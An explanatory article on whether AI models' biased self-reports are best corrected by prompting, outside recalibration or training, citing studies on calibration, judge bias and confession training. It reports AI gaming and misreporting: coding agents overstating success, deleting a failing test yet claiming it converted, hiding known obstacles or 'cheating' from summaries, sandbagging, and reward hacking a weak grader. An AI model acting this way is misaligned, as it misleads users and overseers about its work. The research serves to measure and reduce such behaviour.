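# Should an AI model's reporting biases be corrected by the model itself or by an external recalibrator?

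## What reporting biases are and where they can be corrected

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, make statements about themselves, such as how sure they are of an answer, what they did during a task and why they chose one option over another. These statements are often wrong in a consistent direction, usually one that flatters the model. One remedy is to have the model correct them, either by reviewing its own output or through training that rewards accuracy about itself. The other is to leave the model unchanged and check or correct its statements from outside.

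Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a model that can read files, edit code and run commands) to fix a hundred bugs. The agent reports 90% confidence that each patch (a set of changes to the code) works, and 70 of them do. For one fix, the agent needed a configuration file that was missing, so it guessed at the settings. Its final summary describes the patch but does not mention the missing file.

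Real agents show both faults. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a demanding software benchmark. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that each patch was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. The estimated and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The missing file also has a real counterpart. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its newest models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

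### Reports and their biases

A *report* is anything a model states about its own confidence, work, reasons or behaviour, and also any verdict it gives when someone uses it as a judge. A *reporting bias* is an error in a model's reports that leans consistently in one direction. (The same phrase also names selective publication in medicine and the skewed frequencies of facts in text corpora, where writers mention the unusual more than the ordinary; neither sense matters here.)

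Bias differs from random error because it leans in one direction. If an agent overstates its chances by twenty points on half its patches and understates them by twenty on the other half, its errors are large but cancel out over a hundred patches, and shifting every number up or down would not help. The agent in the example errs upward on average, so anyone who has kept a tally can shift its next number down. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar upward bias. For patches that failed, 62% of the agents' predicted chances of success were 70% or higher, while for patches that worked, only 11% were below 30%.

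Stated confidence is the easiest kind of report to study because anyone can compare it with how often the model is right. It can be surprisingly insensitive to ability. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small open models for a confidence score with each answer on two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8%, but the median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to the confidence that all the models stated.

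Models can misreport their work by making false claims as well as by leaving things out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested how models respond to requests, such as setting reminders, when they lack the necessary tools. Many replied as though they had done the job or would do it. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% of responses for one open model, Qwen3.5, to 59.7% for another, Ministral 3. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found a far lower rate in ordinary use, with severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The first study chose requests that the models could not fulfil, while the second took whatever programmers happened to ask for, so the two rates are compatible.

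A model's account of its reasons is harder to check, because the cause of an answer lies in the model's computation and isn't recorded in any log. One test is to change a single detail of the question and see whether the answer changes. If a model rejects a loan application, citing the applicant's income, but approves the same application with a different postcode, then the postcode affected the decision and the model left it out of its explanation.

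Predictions of the model's own behaviour include whether it will refuse a request or complete a task. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before any coding began, when the estimating agent could read only the task and the existing code. Gemini's estimated chance of success averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks.

A verdict differs from other reports because it need not be about the model itself. People now use models to grade answers, compare essays and approve patches. A judge that consistently scores long answers, or its own, too high has a reporting bias in the same sense as the agent that overstates its chances of success, and the same remedies are available.

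### Where a correction can enter

Training gave the agent its habits long before it worked on the bug. After working on the bug, the agent wrote a summary, which the programmer then read. Each of these stages offers a place to intervene.

Training often rewards only success at the task. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that this leaves open what the model should do after it fails. It may admit the failure, stop without comment, or present the wrong answer as right. They call the admission *failure disclosure*. It is separate from accuracy, because two models can fail the same problems while only one discloses it. A developer who wants models to admit failure can make the reward depend on what the model reports as well.

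Once a model has produced a report, it can attempt *self-correction*, which means reviewing its own output and revising it. *Self-debiasing* is self-correction aimed at a bias rather than at a single mistake. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes the usual procedure in three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The dispute over self-correction is largely about where the feedback comes from.

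In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model gets no new information from tools, people, other models or labels (a *label* is the known truth about a past report, such as whether the patch worked). Suppose the programmer writes back, "Read your summary again and add anything you left out." The agent has only the conversation to work from, but that includes the failed search for the file, so the agent could add the search to its summary. If the agent reruns the tests, the results are new information and the correction is no longer intrinsic, even though the same model writes the revision. Kamoi and colleagues use "self-correction" for both cases. They object to experiments that gave the model the correct answers during the review, since no real user could do that.

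A third place to correct a reporting bias is between the model and the reader. An *external recalibrator* is a procedure outside the model, fitted on past reports and their outcomes, that turns the model's report into a more accurate one. A common version is Platt scaling, which works on the log-odds of a stated probability *c*, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). It multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. The log-odds of 90% are about 2.20 and those of 70% are about 0.85, so leaving the multiplier at 1 and adding −1.35 turns the example agent's 90% into 70%. The same map would turn a stated 95% into about 83%.

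Some outside systems produce their own number instead of adjusting the agent's. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a second model reads a stretch of the coding agent's steps, and a fitted function converts its assessment into a probability of success. If the probability clears a threshold, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives a hint that it may be failing and plans again. After a set number of retries, the system stops and returns the work with a low-confidence flag.

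The last option is to check what the agent did as well as what it reported. A *monitor* is a person or model that checks another model's actions or reports and flags problems. A monitor with the agent's command log can see that the search for the configuration file found nothing and compare that result with the agent's summary.

In the example, a map can change the 90% to 70% without anyone looking at a single patch. For the summary, a map can at most give the rate at which summaries that mention no obstacle have left one out. If that rate is one in ten, the reader can discount the next such summary accordingly. But to learn which file was missing, the programmer needs someone to read the log or the agent to report it.

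### Measuring a report's accuracy

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The agent's claims made with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. *Discrimination* is how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the stated probabilities are. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every patch has no discrimination.

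The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts reports into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The example agent has one group and an ECE of 0.20. Grouping matters because errors in opposite directions can otherwise cancel out. If an agent said 90% about half its patches and 50% about the rest, and 70% of each half worked, its average confidence would match its average success, but its ECE would still be 0.20. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) measured GPT-5.1 agents on five benchmarks and found ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66, with confidence above the success rate on all five.

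The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The example agent scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, but would have scored 0.21 if it had always stated 70%.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The example agent scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

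These measures can disagree. Suppose a second agent gives a 95% chance of success to each of its 70 working patches and 80% to each of its 30 failures. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a programmer who noticed the pattern could discard every bad patch by rejecting those rated 80%. Its ECE is 0.275, worse than that of the agent that gives every patch 90%, because it gives an 80% chance to patches that all fail. Its Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is about 0.19, better than the first agent's.

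Recalibration repairs calibration but not discrimination. Shen proves that any strictly increasing map, meaning one that always turns a higher number into a higher number, leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a map keeps the answers in the same order, so every cut-off on the new scale keeps the same set of answers as some cut-off on the old one. A model can also be right most of the time and still discriminate poorly. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions in Shen's test correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509. The reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were weak at both calibration and discrimination, with ECE between 0.37 and 0.66 and AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

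### Biases a model perceives and biases it does not

The inflated 90% and the missing file may have different causes. The agent's log contains the failed search, so the agent had that information when it wrote the summary. The overconfidence is a pattern across a hundred reports. An agent that starts each bug in a new conversation sees only one patch, so it may see no evidence that its 90% usually means 70%.

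For the purpose of correction, a model *perceives* a bias or an error if it can state the fact when asked or if it records it in its reasoning text, the working it writes out before answering. There is good evidence that models perceive some things they do not report. In one of the sessions Zhang examined, a coding agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. In its summary, it then said that the integration tests had been converted and put a tick beside the line. Forkast, a trade news site, describes a similar pattern in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. The model called certain strategies cheating in its reasoning, but played them down or left them out in its summaries for the user. On a much smaller scale, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looked at three cases in which an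 agent moving through a grid had walked into a wall. When asked directly, the model correctly said in all three that the way was blocked.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how models report failure in a controlled setting. Each of its 100 tasks shows the model a tool call that has plainly failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and asks for a response. Under an ordinary prompt, six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be open about limitations cut that to 9.3%, and a template with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%. None of these prompts added information about the failure, so much of the misreporting cannot have come from ignorance. Most of it also arose under pressure. For the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice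 between fixed options and near zero when the request was neutral. Because every task contained a failure, the experiment cannot show whether the template would also make a model deny real successes.

A model's failure to admit an error does not by itself show which kind of bias is present. Feng and colleagues break an admission of failure into steps. The model has to check its answer, use what it finds, reach a point where it could report, and then begin and complete the report. The weak step differed between tasks. On a grid puzzle, small models hardly checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data, so asking a model for candour would have done little if it had never checked its grid. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models nearly always reached a point where they could have reported a failure, but they differed widely in whether they did. Inserting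 a message that the answer was wrong did not make them report more consistently, which suggests that better information would not have solved the problem there. Supplying the opening words of an admission had a larger effect.

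## The case for asking the model to correct itself

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to be open about their limitations, false claims of success fell by more than half, although the models received no new information about the failures. Supporters of self-correction argue from results like this. A large language model was trained on a great deal of writing about overconfidence, padding and misleading citations, and it can usually describe a fair report when asked. Supporters conclude that the model has the knowledge but does not apply it by default, and that the easiest remedy is a prompt that makes it do so.

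Yin, Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One argue in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) that models that grade answers can correct their own biases. They acknowledge earlier findings that models are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, but reply that a bias is a systematic preference and not a reasoning error, so the model already has what it needs to judge fairly. A model that reads the whole case can also treat a long, correct answer differently from a long, wrong one, whereas a fixed penalty for length treats them alike. To correct for a new bias, the model needs only a description in ordinary words, while a trained bias detector needs new labelled examples.

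Schick and colleagues proposed a form of self-debiasing in 2021, and in 2023 Ganguli and colleagues instructed models to think step by step about how to avoid a biased answer.

Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that models already have the ability to correct their own biases. *I Can Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. In one, Daniel and Susan both get hard maths problems in a job interview, and the model is asked who is good at maths. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The study identified units whose activity reliably differed between biased and unbiased answers, then switched them off. These units made up less than 2% of the parameters, but without them the accuracy of one model, Mistral, fell from 71% to 5%. Switching off randomly chosen units in the same layers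 only lowered it to 63%. Because "can't answer" is always correct on these questions, the units may support withholding an answer in general rather than fairness in particular.

### Warning the judge or asking for a review

Yin and colleagues tested two ways of asking. In most of their tests, a judge model sees a question and two answers and must pick the correct one. They already instruct the judge in their standard prompt to be objective and "avoid any potential bias". They also forbid any explanation, so the judge replies only with the label of its chosen answer.

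*Bias-aware prompting* warns the judge about one particular bias before it decides, and takes a single call to the model. Authority bias, for example, is a tendency to favour answers that cite sources or sound scholarly. The warning for it describes this tendency and explains that fake citations don't make an answer more correct and that a casual answer may still be right. It then tells the judge to go by the facts alone.

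*Two-pass self-debiasing* starts from a verdict that the judge gave under the standard prompt. In the first pass, the same model receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a definition of the bias. It reasons step by step about whether the bias influenced the verdict, then answers yes or no. The prompt allows a yes only on clear, specific evidence, and ambiguous cases count as a no. In the second pass, the model receives the question again, along with its earlier verdict and the critique from the first pass, and chooses an answer, with the option to disregard the critique.

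Neither method needs labels or training, but in both a person tells the model which bias to look for. That is new information, so neither method is intrinsic self-correction by the strict definition.

### The Capital One study

The study covered seven biases, with 500 samples for each. Four came from earlier work: position bias (favouring the answer listed first), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers), bandwagon bias (following claims about what most people prefer) and sentiment bias (favouring a positive tone). Yin and colleagues added authority bias, confidence bias (favouring assertive wording) and formatting bias (favouring a polished layout).

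For these three, another model rewrote pairs of answers so that the wrong one looked impressive and the right one looked plain or hesitant. In one pair, the question is how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct answer, 490, appears in plain text, while the wrong one, 290, has headed steps, typeset equations and a box around the result.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Self-debiasing scored higher than the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where the score fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The largest gain was Gemma's on verbosity, from 76.4% to 91.6%. Three of the 20 gains were under one percentage point, too small to mean much on 500 samples, but improvements in 20 of 21 cases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

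The table gives averages over the three judges, in per cent. The position bias figures are the share of cases in which the judge chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, and the other figures are accuracy.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-debiasing | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
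| Bandwagon | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Sentiment | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confidence | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

Warnings were less dependable. They helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and did harm in seven, by at most 1.8 points. Formatting scores fell for all three judges and verbosity scores for two. This may be because both tests use arithmetic problems. A judge that has to reply with only a label can't write out the sum, and a warning to ignore an answer's length doesn't help with the arithmetic. The critique requires written reasoning, which gives the model a chance to work out that 290 is wrong.

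This also complicates the explanation favored in the study. Some of the gain from self-debiasing may come from the extra reasoning and not from thinking about bias. Separating the two would require a condition in which the judge works through the question again with no mention of bias, and the study did not include one.

The last column shows the results when another model, RBD-8B, wrote the critique. RBD-8B is a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised set of examples) to detect position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias. On the three biases missing from its training, its critiques made the judge's score worse than no correction in five of nine cases, made no difference in one and helped in three, all on authority bias. Overall, the judge's own critique led to a better score than RBD-8B's in 20 of 21 combinations.

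Yin and colleagues attribute the five losses to the unfamiliar biases and expect a critic trained on those biases to do better. Unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation, though, because the outside critic did the most damage on position bias, which its training had covered. With its critiques, Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The comparison is also between one small critic and much more capable judges, so it is weak evidence against outside correction in general.

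To test whether Claude goes easy on its own verdicts, the researchers told it in some runs that the verdict came from a different model. This changed the final scores by at most 0.8 points on any bias.

### Spotting authority bias after the verdict

Authority bias caused the most errors, and the warning worked better against it than self-debiasing for all three judges. Under the standard prompt, Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. Self-debiasing fixed 28 of these errors (26.4%), while the warning fixed 62 (58.5%). The final score implies that, with the warning, Claude also got about three cases wrong that it had previously got right, which did not happen with self-debiasing.

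The low repair rate did not come from ignorance of the facts. In the typical failure, the critique correctly stated that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, then concluded that the verdict was unbiased. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The correct option said, hesitantly, that the MMR vaccine and autism are not linked. The other said that Wakefield had documented a link in 1998. Claude's critique noted that the paper was fraudulent and that the journal had retracted it. But it judged that the verdict seemed to rest on relevance to the question and not on authority, so Claude kept the wrong answer. (The question is a little unfair, since it presupposes that the paper confirmed something.)

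In the critique step, the model has to explain why the judge chose an answer, and it can nearly always find an innocent explanation, especially if the prompt tells it to resolve doubts in favour of "no bias". The warning instructs the judge in advance to give citations no weight, so nobody has to work out whether they would have swayed it. A critique of whether the chosen answer was true might have caught the Wakefield error, because the model had already stated the relevant fact.

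### When nobody has named the bias

A user may not know which bias is at work, so Yin and colleagues ran two more versions of self-debiasing on Claude. In one, Claude critiqued the verdict by considering whether "any systematic bias" had affected it. In the other, they gave Claude definitions of all seven biases without saying which one applied.

On verbosity, the standard prompt scored .940, the critique that named the bias .986 and the generic critique .948. Naming the bias cut wrong verdicts from 30 to 7, while the generic critique left 26. On authority bias the three scores were .788, .844 and .808, so the generic critique achieved about a third of the named critique's gain. It did as well as the named critique on position and sentiment, where their scores differed by less than a point. Differences that small are weak evidence, since the named critique itself scored .918 on position in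 one run and .926 in another.

The paper's conclusion that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as a specific one is fair for position and sentiment but too generous for verbosity and authority, where most of the benefit disappeared. The list of seven definitions did much better on those two, scoring .978 and .844, but on bandwagon bias it scored .944, a point below the standard prompt.

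So the judge didn't need to know which bias was present, as long as the right one was on the list. Someone running an AI judge could reasonably include a checklist of known biases in every review. A bias missing from the list is harder to catch. The model may notice it when asked a generic question, but otherwise someone has to expose it by other means, as with the changed postcode in the loan example. The generic question was tested only on Claude, the strongest of the three judges, and weaker models may need more help.

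### Obstacles that coding agents leave out

The judge study concerns verdicts on other people's answers. For reports that leave out a known obstacle, such as the missing configuration file in the coding example, the best evidence comes from a developer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the newest models showed this tendency in two of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On most of the others, they scored about the same as their predecessor. OpenAI then substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

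OpenAI used bias-aware prompting in Codex, adding an instruction after its own tests showed that the model left information out of accounts of its work. The omissions then became less common, which supports the view that the model often has the information and leaves it out, but they didn't disappear. The method also requires developers to know about the bias beforehand. The instruction is part of Codex, so a developer who uses the same model in another product has to know about the problem and write something similar.

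The example agent's inflated confidence is less suited to self-correction. If warned that coding agents overstate their chances, the agent would know to go below 90%, but without the tally of past patches it would not know how far. If it overreacted and said 50%, it would be 20 points too low.

### Mixed results on social bias

Most research on prompted debiasing deals with social bias, such as stereotypes about gender, age or disability. Its results are much less consistent than the judge study's.

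Some results are strongly favourable. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) asked models to review descriptions of people in various professions, half of which used "he" or "she" for no reason. The review removed 77% of the biased responses and kept 94.3% of the unbiased ones. This is a favourable case because a needless pronoun is easy to see. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when reviewing its translations for offensive content ranged from 63.1% to 86.8%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

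*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several prompts for reducing bias across seven models. One of its tests uses ambiguous questions, such as whether a colleague who jogs or a colleague who uses a wheelchair is the productive one. A response counts as bias-free if it goes against the stereotype or declines to choose. A warning about bias raised the score of DeepSeek's chat model from 54% to 74% but barely changed Llama 3.1's, which went from 52.41% to 52.55%. Asking a model to review its answer raised every model's score, by between 10 points for Mistral and 41 for Qwen3. In a separate test with open-ended conversations, the warning raised Llama's score from 77% to 89%.

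On the ambiguous questions, prompting methods also scored higher on average than retraining methods for all six models that the researchers could retrain. But the scoring overstates the success of any method that pushes hard against stereotypes. A model that always picked the wheelchair user would score 100% despite a consistent bias in the other direction, while one that chose at random between the two colleagues would score 50%, close to where six of the seven models started. A higher score can therefore come from a model learning to answer "I can't tell" or from its bias reversing.

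The clearest negative result comes from *Bias after Prompting* (2025), in which Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple asked models which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The carpenter rang the nurse because she was running late", it could be either. For each occupation, they measured how much the model's rate of choosing it changed between male and female pronouns, then averaged the size of that gap over 40 occupations. An unbiased model would score zero. Llama 3 8B scored 27.79% with an ordinary prompt. Both forms of self-debiasing made the bias slightly worse, raising the score to 29.03% when the model first explained which stereotypes might be involved and to 29.59% when it reconsidered its answer.

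Llama 3 8B is a much weaker model than the judges in the Capital One study, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ. George's fruit adds up to 490, so a judge that checks the sum can discover that it was wrong. If a sentence is ambiguous and the model decides that "she" is the nurse, its answer looks reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of such choices. Most of Llama's bias was in ambiguous sentences, where its bias score was 48.69%, compared with 7.30% on sentences with a definite answer.

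Other prompts did reduce the bias in Llama 3 8B. One method had the model answer with neutral placeholders in the sentence before it saw the original words, and this brought the score down to 5.67%. Telling the model that most people in an occupation were of the less stereotypical gender cut it to 9.33%, but tended to reverse the bias instead of removing it. Neither method worked consistently across models. With placeholders, the pattern of bias across occupations in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B still matched the original pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. (A correlation tracks the pattern and not the size, so the bias could have shrunk while keeping its shape.)

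Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. If so, the method should work better as models improve, which is consistent with the good results from the newer judges. Their own data support the idea less clearly. Llama 3 70B did much better than the 8B version on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but with the placeholder method its correlation stayed at 0.88, while the smaller model's fell to 0.69.

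Prompted debiasing can also fail when a user works against it. Zhang and colleagues tested it under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions, and Mistral's performance dropped by 15.86%. They responded by training the small set of units they had linked to unbiased answers, so the model no longer needed a debiasing prompt.

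## The case for training the model to report accurately

OpenAI's instruction about obstacles helps only in products that include it, while training could make accurate reporting the model's default. Supporters of training attribute biased reports to the way models are rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the grader favors work that looks complete, the coding agent gets a higher score by not mentioning the missing file.

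Rewards can distort stated confidence too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives an admission of ignorance the same 0 as an error. The model therefore learns to guess, and the reward doesn't discourage it from sounding sure.

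The proposed remedy is to reward the model for accurate reports as well as good work. Something outside the model has to judge the reports, but only during training, and if training succeeds, the model then reports accurately without help. Some developers fine-tune a model on a record of its own behaviour. Others change the reward, either by rewarding accurate confessions or by applying a scoring rule to the model's stated confidence.

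### How confessions work

A *confession* is a separate report on whether the model followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes testing the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model.

The model first answers the user as usual. A system message from the developer then instructs the model to report on that answer. The report lists every objective the answer should have met, including those the user only implied, and then assesses whether the answer met each one. It ends with any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. In the coding example, the report would list "use the project's actual settings" as an objective, mark it as failed, and cite the search that found no file.

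During training, one reward scores the main answer for correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. Suppose the agent guesses some settings that happen to pass the tests and earn full marks. It keeps those marks whether or not it confesses to the guess, but confessing earns a second reward for honesty, which it risks losing if it hides the guess. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line through which wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained.

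The confession grader has no labels, so a model could try to fool it as well. OpenAI's researchers expect honesty to be the better strategy because a true account is easier to support than a false one. Barak and colleagues give an example in which a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also trick the grader half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the exact lines of code, and if the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

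The same comparison suggests that the method would fail on subtle shortcuts. If the grader would accept a denial 99% of the time, it has to accept a true account even more often, and subtle shortcuts are hard to explain. A grader can check a specific admission fairly easily, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong is about as hard as checking the original work.

### What the confession experiments found

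OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting flaws in a test. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it failed to confess. If half of the responses broke an instruction, about 9% of violations would have gone unconfessed, compared with 44% if only a tenth did.

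In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's actual length. Its scores from the weak grader rose while its true accuracy, as judged by a stronger model, fell. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that honesty can be the easier strategy even when the grader is easy to fool. Word counts are a favourable case, though, because a grader can confirm a miscount once it is told which sentence to check.

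Most of the unconfessed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. A reward for honesty encourages the model to report honestly, but the model can't report an error it hasn't detected. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar divide among agents that use software tools. When the input stated that a tool had failed, the agents reported the failure honestly. Most of their invented results came from cases where they had to infer the failure.

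Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to mark an objective as failed, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which includes a warning that developers will not deploy the model if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

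A separate report may add little unless it has its own training reward. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model with no special training was prompted to write a structured self-report alongside its answer, and the report mirrored the answer's prose. This is a single case study, and the model wrote the report and the answer together, whereas a confession comes after the answer.

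Confessions might also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, even if the model answers every question on the form honestly, as Barak and colleagues note. The bias checks in the judge study had a similar weakness, since they worked best when someone had named the bias. Barak and colleagues suggest using confessions alongside a monitor that reads the model's reasoning text, where unexpected problems may show up.

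Confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so in principle it could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main task. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without affecting the answers.

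### Why a scoring rule rewards honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer. If *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

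*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose the answer has a true probability *p* of being correct. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², which equals 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one earns −*c*². The expected reward is therefore

*p*(2*c* − *c*²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term lowers the expected reward unless *c* equals *p*, so the model maximises its expected reward by reporting honestly. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For a patch with a 70% chance of working, the coding agent would earn 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.45 by stating 90%. Under the ordinary reward, it would earn 0.70 on average either way.

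The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With some other proper scoring rules, this strategy can still earn more than an honest attempt, even when correctness is also rewarded. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Adding it to the reward for correctness, an answer with an honestly stated 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. With the Brier score instead, the same answers earn 0.25 and 0.

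Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed at least one of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. A model rewarded only for correctness answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward cut the error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%.

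Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training did. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. Unlike a prompt, the reward penalises the model according to the size of the gap between its stated confidence and the correctness of its answer.

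A reward can also teach a model to flag doubt in words. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the marker doesn't change the answer, the model scores higher on average by using it whenever its chance of being right is below about 57%. Factual errors with no marker fell from 48.5% of wrong answers before training to 4.3% afterwards.

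### What training adds to later recalibration

A developer could leave the model as it is and recalibrate its stated confidence afterwards. One simple method, temperature scaling, uses a single fitted number to move all probabilities towards or away from 50%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied it to a badly overconfident model that answered medical questions. The stated values ranged from 50% to 100% before scaling and from 50% to about 62% after it. The answers' ranking by confidence stayed the same, so discrimination did not improve. Platt scaling did not improve discrimination either in any of the 22 combinations of model and test that Shen tried.

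Training can change how a model ranks its answers by confidence, because the model can lower its confidence in one answer and not another. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, AUROC rose from 0.50 under the correctness reward, which is no better than chance, to 0.69 under the combined reward. They also trained separate models of the same size to judge the answers, and the best of these reached 0.66. On six datasets not used in training, the model trained with the combined reward led by more, 0.68 to 0.60. On maths problems, the separate judges did better, scoring 0.78 to its 0.67. A second model can therefore also improve discrimination, but it has to be trained and run as well.

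Guo and colleagues compared training to several alternatives on five sets of factual questions. They trained the model with the same reward as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, written in a different form.

| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
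| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| Temperature scaling adjusted to each input | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on target confidence levels (two versions) | 0.204–0.226 | 7.3–8.6% | 21.1–22.4% |
| Training with the combined reward | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

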